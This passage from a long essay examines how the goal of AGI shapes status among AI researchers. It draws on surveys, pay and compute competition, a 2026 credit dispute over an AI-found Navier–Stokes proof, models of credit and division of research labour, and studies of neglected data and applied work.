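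Working for a company doesn't seem to be what matters either. In the London survey, 7% of respondents from firms named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of those from universities. Most firms that employ AI researchers are not trying to build AGI, and their staff may have to explain to managers and customers why a product can't do what they read about in a newspaper. So the useful comparison is probably between a few frontier labs and everyone else, including the rest of the industry.

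The interviews have further weaknesses. The first author alone developed the categories for sorting the participants' remarks, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify each participant's position, which is slightly awkward in a study that includes Anthropic's researchers. A programme that trains AI safety researchers funded the study. These weaknesses give little reason to doubt the quotations, but the finding that academics are more sceptical is based on only nine academics.

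It may also be going out of date. Field reports that self-improving AI is gaining ground in universities, and that ICLR, one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on it in 2026. PhD students who can publish on the subject at ICLR are less likely to look like crackpots for mentioning it.

### China and Europe

Much less is known about national differences. A professor from China who had written about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, told Field and colleagues that readers did not think it was possible. Other participants who knew Chinese research communities also reported widespread scepticism. The professor described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make money with AI. That can't be true of every company, because DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, openly describes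 AGI as its aim. People can also doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible and still strongly want to build AGI.

Participants with experience of Europe, particularly Germany and the United Kingdom, reported similar scepticism. One PhD student contrasted it with the "completely different mindset" of Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues rightly call their international findings speculative.

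The large surveys add little. In the London survey, 29% of respondents lived in the European Union, 11% worked in the UK and 8% in China. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference on any major issue between researchers in the UK and the rest, which counts slightly against a distinctive British scepticism. But "the rest" covered 91 other countries, and Silicon Valley would have been a small part of it. The contrast that participants noticed may therefore be between Silicon Valley and almost everywhere else, including most of the United States, in which case national averages would hide it.

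### Opinion since the mathematical proofs

The London and AAAI surveys and the interviews took place before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems began to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In 2025 some sceptical interviewees said that models lacked creativity, research taste or the ability to produce truly new ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is strong evidence against that objection, at least within mathematics. The 76% who doubted that scaling could produce AGI might well answer differently now. They might also say that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction will be important.

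On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This does not necessarily mean that opinion has reversed since the AAAI survey, in which 70% opposed a halt. The new figure combines people who would slow development with people who would stop it, and many of the former could also have opposed a halt. The result would also be much more surprising if the sample came from across the field than if it consisted of safety specialists.

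Researchers can want to slow down and still think highly of the goal. The 1,386 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for tools to control the speed of automated AI research, and most of them presumably went on building it. People seldom ask for such tools unless they think the research could advance.

### Belief is different from prestige

These studies measure what researchers expect, want or fear, but include little about whom they admire. Most AI researchers could be indifferent to AGI and still treat a job offer from a frontier lab as the highest honour in the field, much as many doctors look up to neurosurgery without wanting to practise it. Half the field could also expect AGI and still think less of colleagues who talk about it. The closest evidence on status is a handful of people's remarks about what leaders encourage and what colleagues deride.

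Sociologists have measured prestige directly in other professions. In a 2008 study, the Norwegian researchers Dag Album and Steinar Westin asked doctors and medical students to rate 38 diseases from 1 to 9 by the prestige they thought health workers in general gave them. Heart attacks and brain tumours came near the top and fibromyalgia near the bottom. A similar study in AI could ask researchers to rate topics such as general-purpose agents, crop disease, fairness and hardware design. It would show which topics carry prestige, but not why. General-purpose agents might score well because the work is difficult, pays well or is done at the most famous laboratories.

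An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would read short profiles of imaginary colleagues and rate how much they respected each one or would like to hire them. Two versions of a profile would list the same publications, employer, salary and computing budget. In one, the person's stated aim would be AGI, and in the other it would be something narrower, such as better medical diagnosis. If the experimenters assigned the versions at random, the effect of the goal would be

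average rating with the AGI aim − average rating with the narrower aim

Keeping the employer the same would rule out Merton's Matthew effect, because a famous laboratory's name couldn't produce the difference. Keeping the salary and budget constant would rule out money as the cause. The experimenters would need to report results for lab staff, academics, funders and journalists separately. If the interview participants are right, the result could be positive in the labs and negative in universities, and an average over both groups might be near zero and hide two strong effects.

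It would also help to ask each person how they think their colleagues would rate the same profile. Researchers who privately doubt the value of AGI may still pursue it if they believe their colleagues admire it, and they could easily be wrong. The London team, quoted in Tech Brew, thinks the range of opinion among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". If so, many researchers may be trying to impress colleagues who share their doubts.

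## How does the goal bring researchers status?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on status is what researchers visibly gain, such as pay, computing power, famous results and public influence. Most of these would impress colleagues whatever the researcher was trying to build, so it is hard to tell how much the goal of AGI adds to their status.

### Pay and the hiring contest

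In 2025 technology companies competed for AI researchers much as football clubs compete for players. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after people received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta did much of the bidding, to staff its new superintelligence team. According to the *New York Times*, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently left a doctoral programme, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

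A shortage of skilled researchers can explain such pay even without the goal of AGI. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who finds a way to get 2% more out of it adds $200 million a year in value, even if the company only uses its computers to rank advertisements. But few companies would have budgets that large if their investors did not believe in something like AGI, so the goal may raise pay indirectly.

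When newspapers print researchers' pay, it also becomes a public ranking. This matters more in a field where many of the best-paid people can't publish their methods and earn citations for them. Curi notes that the labs also largely let researchers celebrate their triumphs and criticise rivals on the social network X, a perk that helps make up for the missing citations.

Some researchers turned Meta down, but this is weak evidence that they valued a mission more than money, because most of them stayed at other companies pursuing AGI and some held shares they expected to rise. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern used a better method. He compared different job offers made to the same biologist, so that differences in ability could not distort the result, and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered lower salaries. A similar study in AI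 could compare offers for AGI work and other work that came with the same computing power and freedom to publish. It would show how much pay researchers give up to work on AGI, though not whether they do it for the esteem or because they believe in the work.

The hiring contest involved few people. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers a much larger group, the 25,677 people who had papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, using a sample of more than 10,000. It found that 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% in the United States, down from 46%. Peking University had replaced Google as the leading institution.

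The Carnegie Endowment treats these authors as the field's elite, but conference papers don't include work that the labs keep private. Google may have lost first place because its researchers published less, because Chinese universities grew, or both. Where researchers work also depends on more than admiration. The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose from 57% to 69%, which the report attributes to a booming job market there and tighter American visa rules. Still, the researchers with the most conference papers now seem to be different people from the highest paid, since many of the papers come from universities, often Chinese ones, while the largest pay packages are at a few American companies.

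### Computing power as a sign of rank

Zuckerberg told *The Information* in July 2025 that people he recruited used to ask how much of the company they would run, but AI researchers asked for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips that train AI models. Rank in a frontier lab seems to depend at least as much on the number of chips a person has as on the number of subordinates, which partly determines a manager's rank in most organisations.

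A large allocation of computing power shows colleagues which projects the leadership believes in. It also helps produce the results that justify the next allocation, so Merton's Matthew effect applies here as well as to citations. A small allocation can be a public snub. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he complained that it had been struggling for computing power.

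The gap between labs and universities is even wider. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers, who typically had between one and eight GPUs for a few days at a time. Academics can earn respect by achieving a lot with few GPUs, but they can't compete for the results that take the most computing.

Researchers in other fields also gain status from a generous share of scarce equipment. Astronomers compete for telescope time, and physicists for time on particle accelerators. But the goal of AGI may create a demand for chips that has no limit. A company that only wanted better translation software would eventually find that more chips weren't worth the cost, while one that wants a machine able to do almost anything has no obvious point at which to stop. Chips therefore stay scarce inside even the richest labs, and a large share of them remains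 a sign of favour.

### Mathematical results as trophies

The mathematical proofs of 2026 gave the labs results they could show to people who don't read benchmark tables. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* mentions two earlier results from the same year. An internal OpenAI model solved a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain systems of polynomials can be reversed. The magazine credits the first result to a model and the second to a person who used one, two ways of giving credit that came into conflict in September.

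The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million, as one of its seven Millennium Prizes, to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed. Mathematicians call this blowup. Under the official rules, anyone trying to prove that blowup can happen may choose the outside force, as long as it is smooth. Without viscosity (ν = 0), the equations become the Euler equations, and many mathematicians saw blowup there as a step towards the full problem.

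*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that blowup can happen. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work by themselves, took part and that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI spent more than the prize was worth and does not intend to claim it. The work was not tied to an immediate product, and the company presented the answer as evidence of how fast its systems were improving. OpenAI may have learned something useful about its model, but the publicity was probably worth at least as much.

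### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and involved neither employer. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the pair worked for almost a year, heavily used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

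On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Altman later wrote on X that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

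Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, contacted Alpöge to coordinate the two announcements. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he wrote that an internal model had found the proof "with very little human input" and promised the pair "all the academic accolades". Buckmaster then spoke to OpenAI on 6 September, without Alpöge.

Buckmaster and Bubeck disagree about what happened next. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. The two men may be describing the same proposal. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin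 your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording, but says he was responding to unfounded accusations and withdrew the remark at once. Altman said that Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either account.

Buckmaster turned down OpenAI's offers. According to Scientific American, he posted the night before OpenAI's announcement that he and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem. He also published his complaint, questioning whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work.

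Altman says that the two approaches appear to differ, and Bubeck says his team saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work until its release. Some similarity would not be surprising because, according to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed. A model trained on the published literature could have found the strategy there. It is still unclear whether the rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge helped OpenAI's team decide where to look.

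The pair also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says it did not access their data while working on the proof, but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. TNW suggests that settling the matter would require knowing which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

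The argument over human input is perhaps the most unusual part. Scientists normally want credit for their contribution, and disputes start when somebody plays it down. But for OpenAI, the proof was more impressive if people had done less, and Bubeck played down his own team's contribution. He said its members had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. Buckmaster replied that the claim of very little human input had turned out to be untrue.

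This also explains how OpenAI could offer the academic honours to two outsiders, one of whom worked for its main competitor. OpenAI was willing to give up much of the recognition that, in Merton's account, scientists receive for a discovery, as long as the public knew what its model could do. Under its offer, Buckmaster would have become lead author of a proof he hadn't found.

Other mathematicians did not fully accept the company's view of who deserved praise. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled by the solution but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that on 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter criticising AI labs for putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, giving credit and passing on understanding.

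The esteem in this case came from solving a famous problem. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa won some of the warmest praise for work that had nothing to do with AGI. But the goal helps explain why a company without expertise in fluids wanted the result. Investors in a software business would find a proof about fluids only mildly interesting, but much more so if they think the same system will soon do everything else.

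### Belonging to the serious people

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2026 that "taking AGI seriously" had become a test of whether somebody was a serious and good person. If so, even researchers without money, chips or results can gain status from the goal by showing the right attitude. People who want to stop AGI could pass the test as easily as those who want to build it, but a crop scientist who thinks AGI is irrelevant would fail, even if their work saved many harvests.

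An episode at Anthropic fits this argument. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed Coxon's concerns, according to Curi. Most employers would expect staff to keep their distance from someone who had just denounced the company. The colleagues seem to have thought concern about AGI mattered more than loyalty, although they may just have agreed with the criticism.

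Company leaders have appealed to the same feeling. After Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers in 2025, Altman told remaining staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He may well have meant it, but praising employees' sense of mission also costs a company much less than matching a rival's offer.

One objection to Ngo is that the moral judgement may be reasonable. Doctors think less of a colleague who ignores evidence about infection, and few people would call that a status game. Someone who believes that AGI could kill everyone will naturally think it irresponsible to dismiss that risk. A sincere belief can still decide who gets respect, so this objection doesn't refute Ngo, but it does mean that the respect isn't necessarily shallow.

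The test also can't be very strict. A lab researcher told Field and colleagues that internal discussions of self-improving AI included people who did not believe in AGI. Outside the labs, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has ridiculed fears of an AI takeover for years and remains one of the most honoured people in the field. LeCun does want to build machines with human-level intelligence, though, and objects more to the term AGI than to the goal. Ngo's argument is most plausible for the frontier labs and the safety organisations around them, where people see the same colleagues at work, at conferences and at parties.

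Working for an AI company can also lower a researcher's standing. Alpöge was fully qualified to be a co-author, but Bubeck said he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic, because Alpöge worked for Anthropic and the pair had used its internal models for their Euler proof.

### Authority over the future

Lab leaders also gain standing as people who can tell the public what is coming. Barkett uses the term "vanguard vision" for a picture of the future that people believe partly because its author is so close to the technology. Altman's 2024 essay sums up decades of rival methods and risky investments as "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this summary makes particular companies' choices look like a fact of nature that nobody could sensibly oppose.

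Amodei's essay is about ten times as long and much more cautious in tone. He begins by saying that he dislikes grandiosity and doesn't want to sound like a propagandist. He then suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years and double the human lifespan. Barkett finds that Amodei's opening doesn't narrow the claims that follow, as an ordinary caveat would, and mainly makes him seem more trustworthy.

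Barkett's most ambitious claim is that such essays help create the authority they seem to express. The main evidence is that two competitors wrote essays with the same structure, despite having different styles and good reasons to distinguish themselves. But both men were chief executives explaining how their company's technology could benefit humanity, and the head of a drug company might well have written something similar. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared commercial pressures may explain part of the resemblance, but has no comparison company to test this.

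The study has no evidence about readers, so it also can't show whether the essays raised anyone's opinion of the two executives. According to Curi, some of the researchers who work for them now have nearly as much influence as they do over the debate on AI safety and regulation, because those researchers are so hard to replace.

### Is the goal only decoration?

A sceptic could explain most of this status with money and working systems. Companies pay researchers well because few people can do the work, and mathematicians admire proofs because they are hard to find. On this view, AGI is just the name companies give their plans, and a company with equally good models but no grand ambition would attract the same admiration.

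Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the goal and the money can't be neatly separated. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so investors can't easily check the promise and can keep believing in it. The vagueness also lets a company revise its plans after a setback, whereas a company that promised a new kind of insulin would find failure much harder to explain away. Venture capitalists fund the promise, which makes it look more credible.

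This account of how the funding continued is plausible, but it rests on theory and on statements by AGI's promoters, with no data on researchers. It also fits the events of 2026 less well than those of 2023. Although a company's claim that it will transform civilisation can't be checked yet, anyone with a proof checker can test whether its model has solved a mathematics problem.

A researcher doesn't need to pursue AGI to reach the top of science. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs new proteins, and half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who built a system that predicts the shapes of existing ones. Baker has spent his career on proteins, while Hassabis co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, but the Nobel committee honoured both halves for work on proteins. The goal may still have helped DeepMind get there,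 because the company raised its early money on the promise of AGI.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. The fund made its co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, rich, but few AI researchers abroad had heard of him. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with AGI as its aim. Most people outside the field hadn't heard of it until January 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at a much lower price. DeepSeek had the goal and the money for well over a year before it became famous, so its fame probably came from R1.

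Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is better evidence that the goal brings status. In April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, although it had not released a product. They were paying for Sutskever's record as well as his ambition, and it is hard to imagine an unknown researcher raising even a hundredth as much with the same plan. The goal probably adds most to an existing reputation, because it gives people a reason to expect more from the researcher's next result. That would help explain why the goal made Sutskever's company worth billions but made people think Goertzel was a nutcase in the 1990s. By 2025, however, investors had also seen language models work.

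## Which research problems gain attention, and which lose it?

If pursuing AGI raises a researcher's standing, it should also influence what other researchers choose to work on. Models from the philosophy of science show how extra credit for one problem can leave too few people working on others. Studies of AI research find that some work is neglected, especially data preparation and research on specific practical problems. But this neglect began long before AGI became respectable again, so the goal of AGI can explain only part of it.

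### How credit divides researchers among problems

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives a single chemist the better chance. If all of them sensibly choose it, nobody builds models, and the group fails if only a model would have revealed the answer.

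Kitcher imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize. If n people use a method that succeeds with probability p(n), each of them wins with probability p(n)/n. Crowding therefore makes a method less attractive, and some of the chemists start building models instead. Kitcher concluded that a desire for fame can sometimes serve science better than a desire for truth alone. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a similar case for giving all the credit to the first discoverer. This rule distributes people efficiently among projects when a second success would add little to the first.

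But credit can also steer people badly. Suppose that 100 researchers must choose between two projects, A and B. A project with n people succeeds with probability n/(n + 20), so 20 people have an even chance and 80 people have an 80% chance. If the project succeeds, its members share one unit of credit equally. Each member can therefore expect

(1/n) × n/(n + 20) = 1/(n + 20)

units of credit. Once 50 people work on each project, nobody gains by switching. Each project then has a 71% chance of success, and the expected number of successes is 1.43.

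Now suppose that success at A earns three times as much credit, perhaps because A is part of a more glamorous goal. If n people work on A, then 100 − n work on B, and each of those can expect 1/(120 − n). People move to A until both projects offer the same expected credit:

3/(n + 20) = 1/(120 − n), so n = 85

| People on A and B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Expected value if A and B are worth the same | Expected value if A is worth three times as much |
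|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 71% | 71% | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| 69 and 31 | 78% | 61% | 1.38 | 2.93 |
| 85 and 15 | 81% | 43% | 1.24 | 2.86 |

If the projects are equally valuable to society, the extra credit reduces the expected value by about 13%, from 1.43 to 1.24. Moving 35 people from B to A raised A's chance of success by only ten percentage points and lowered B's by 28.

Even if a success at A really is worth three times as much, and so may deserve three times the credit, credit in proportion to value puts 85 people on A when the best number is about 69. Each of the 85 receives 1/85 of the credit for any success, but A's chance of success would barely fall if one of them left, so that person contributes only about a fifth of their share of the credit. The loss is small in this case, at 2.86 instead of 2.93. But an even split would also give 2.86, so tripling the credit for A does no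 more good than adding none. About 1.7 times the credit would produce the best split.

The example assumes that researchers care only about credit, are equally able, can switch projects freely, and know the odds and how many people work on each project. It also assumes that nobody enters or leaves the field and that progress on one project doesn't affect the other. The last two assumptions fit AI poorly. A glamorous goal can attract newcomers, so B's share of the field may shrink even if B loses no people. Progress on A may also help B, as when a hospital team uses a general language model instead of building its own.

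In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists who could see only some of their colleagues. The scientists were scattered over a surface on which distance represented how easily two people could communicate, and each saw only the colleagues within a certain radius. They chose between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that maximum. At a radius of 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project, a serious misallocation, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. The simulation rewarded scientists for how much they added to a project's chance of success, so limited knowledge of colleagues was enough to cause crowding even under a sensible system of credit.

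Preprints probably help AI researchers see what others are doing. But frontier labs keep much of their work private, so a university group can spend a year on a problem that a lab has already solved.

Some neglected methods also need a minimum number of people before they achieve much. Kitcher noticed that nobody then gains by leaving the popular method on their own, even if everyone would benefit if a larger group moved. He thought powerful laboratory heads could help, because their students move with them. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, considered several other ways one research programme could end up with far too many people.

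Credit affects how researchers work as well as what they work on. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that rewarding the first discoverer systematically discourages replication, since the person who checks a result can't be first. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, races to publish first also lower the quality of the work. In a field that gives most of its credit for new capabilities, researchers will therefore probably check results too little, even in the subject they favour most.

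### The low status of data work

AI systems learn from data, so somebody has to collect, label and correct it. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people applying AI to problems such as cancer detection, farming and wildlife poaching. Twenty-three worked in or on projects based in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The title comes from an interviewee in Indian healthcare.

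Participants described building models as the route to prestige and promotion. New models led to publications and citations, which helped people get jobs. Employers found improvements to data hard to track and seldom rewarded them, and clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data. University courses taught students with clean, ready-made datasets, but 74% of the participants had to collect data from scratch, and many felt unprepared for it.

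Poor data caused serious failures. Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further trouble later, and 92% of the participants in their study had experienced at least one. For example, a model for detecting eye disease was trained on very clean images and failed in use when there were specks of dust. In a wildlife project in India, a model predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed its predictions. The data turned out to be missing most past attacks, so the model could have sent patrols to the wrong places.

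The study can't show how common these problems are across AI, because the team, which worked at Google, found participants partly through its own contacts and chose fields where mistakes can hurt people. But participants described the problems in interviews between May and July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. They also blamed publication habits, tight deadlines and clients who expected "magic", all of which could exist without anyone believing in AGI.

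Since then, data has become much more valuable to the frontier labs. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its superintelligence work. So the pursuit of very general AI can raise the price of data and make the head of a data company famous, but that doesn't mean the people who label images or check medical records have gained any prestige.

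### Research that starts from a practical problem

Application-driven research starts from a real problem and succeeds if it helps with that problem. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) complained that the field had lost touch with such problems, citing a count of papers from the 2011 ICML conference. Of 152 papers, 148 included experiments. Of those 148, 57 used artificial data, 55 used datasets from a popular archive at the University of California, Irvine, and only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from.

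The archive's datasets included measurements of irises and descriptions of mushrooms. Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, saw no sign that years of competition over them had helped botanists. The usual scores also don't show whether a system is good enough to use in practice. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Wagstaff pointed to a better model, a system for detecting when babies lack oxygen during labour. Its developers worked with doctors and showed that it could have caught half of the cases early enough to intervene, with false alarms in 7.5% of healthy cases.

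Twelve years later, *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) described many of the same problems. It contrasts application-driven research with the more common "methods-driven" research, which develops general techniques and tests them on standard benchmarks. Three popular benchmarks and testbeds alone received about 26,000 citations in 2023. But methods that score well on them can do worse than expected elsewhere. On many satellite-image tasks, an old technique that combines simple decision trees works better than a celebrated newer one.

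Rolnick and colleagues describe how reviewers penalise application-driven papers. Some reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks even where those make no sense, and some dismiss a whole field, such as agriculture, as a niche. Others think a method is too simple, or assume that if it works so well, somebody must have thought of it before. Hiring committees also penalise this work, because gathering data in a hospital or a forest takes time and applicants who do it tend to have fewer papers. Many senior researchers in these areas entered them only after securing jobs and recognition by other means.

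This account comes from people who do such work, and they don't report rejection rates. A fair test would compare applied and methods papers of similar quality, but that would be difficult because the dispute is partly about what quality means. Still, Rolnick and colleagues give good examples of applied work that later helped the whole field. For example, researchers developed Fourier neural operators to solve equations of fluid flow, and others now use them to increase the resolution of climate data and predict the properties of materials.

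*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) reports that machine learning conferences are still reluctant to accept papers that apply existing methods without inventing new ones. It concedes that reviewers have a reasonable concern, since a useful hospital project may teach other machine learning researchers nothing. Such a paper might belong in a medical journal. But a young researcher in a computer science department may get little credit for advising a hospital on how to use a standard tool properly, even though this can do more good than inventing a new one.

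### The values stated in influential papers

The most cited papers give some idea of what the field rewards. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line and noted every quality presented as desirable.

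Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 68% mentioned neither such a need nor any effect on society. Possible harms were discussed in 1%.

In machine learning, "generalisation" usually means that a system performs well on examples it wasn't trained on. A program that recognises only one crop disease can generalise in this sense, so the 89% doesn't measure interest in AGI. Researchers also don't always explain in a paper why they care about a problem. Deciding which values appeared in a paper took judgement too, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately. Still, readers would have to disagree enormously to close the gap between 96% and 15%.

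The figure for harms is probably out of date, because NeurIPS asked for broader impact statements in 2020, after the last papers in the sample. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to many more areas of computer science. But it leaves to future work whether papers with particular values attract more citations or funding, which is the question that matters most here.

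### Has AI research narrowed?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos used software to identify the topics of AI preprints and calculated how evenly the research was spread among them. They found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing, a milder result than the title suggests. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research and was cited more. Companies concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, health and the effects of AI on society.

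Klinger and colleagues worry that the field could become stuck with one approach before anyone knows all its drawbacks, as happened with the petrol engine. A field that pursues several approaches can switch if the favourite fails, and can also combine ideas. AlphaGo, for example, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with an older technique for searching through possible moves.

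More recent studies find that much of the field has shifted to language models. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found 16,193 papers about language models at 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024 (*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*). *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five AI venues from 2017 to 2025 and finds that the ranking of topics changed abruptly at all five after 2022. At one venue for language research, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, once the leading topic, peaked around 2019 and then levelled off. Work on finding names in text and correcting grammar stayed at about the same low level throughout.

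So these older topics made up a smaller share of a growing conference, but the number of researchers working on them may not have fallen. The dominant subject also became more varied again, with new topics such as models that handle images and systems that look up documents before answering. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds a similar pattern in more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. Research on agents, reasoning across text and images, and safety grew between 2020 and 2025, while translation and methods for analysing networks levelled off.

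Whether the field has narrowed depends on how one groups its topics. If "language models" is one topic, the field has narrowed dramatically. But a paper on detecting fraud with a language model and one on translating poetry may share little except the tool. Some older problems may also have become easier. If a general model already translates well, fewer people need to work on translation.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares papers by the phrases they contain. It treats each paper as a distribution over phrases and measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of papers:

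d(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two papers' distributions, M is their average, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for papers with identical distributions and 1 for papers with no phrases in common. If the average distance falls, papers are becoming more alike.

Physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. Health and the life sciences appeared to narrow sharply, but much of that change came from papers becoming more alike in format, and it disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Computer science, whose researchers study language models as well as use them, appeared to be the exception, converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. This pattern makes it less likely that language models narrow every science whose researchers use them.

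Companies probably influence the choice of topics more than their share of papers suggests. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded 0.6% of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The recent drop may only mean that companies published elsewhere or kept results private. But 55% of the highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019 in the study by Birhane and colleagues had an author at a company, up from 24% ten years earlier.

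*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,527 generative AI papers from a group of corporate labs between January 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for shared authorship. These papers averaged 78 citations each, far more than university papers. Other researchers often cite a lab's paper because they use the model it describes, so fame can't fully explain the gap. Earlier research listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that papers from industrial teams were more likely to change the direction of later work and to propose record-breaking models.

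### What the frontier labs put first

Publications are a poor guide to the priorities of secretive AI labs, but their announcements and products suggest that the labs put coding, mathematics and the automation of AI research first. Field and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has named automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, and that the company plans to build automated researchers that improve AI further.

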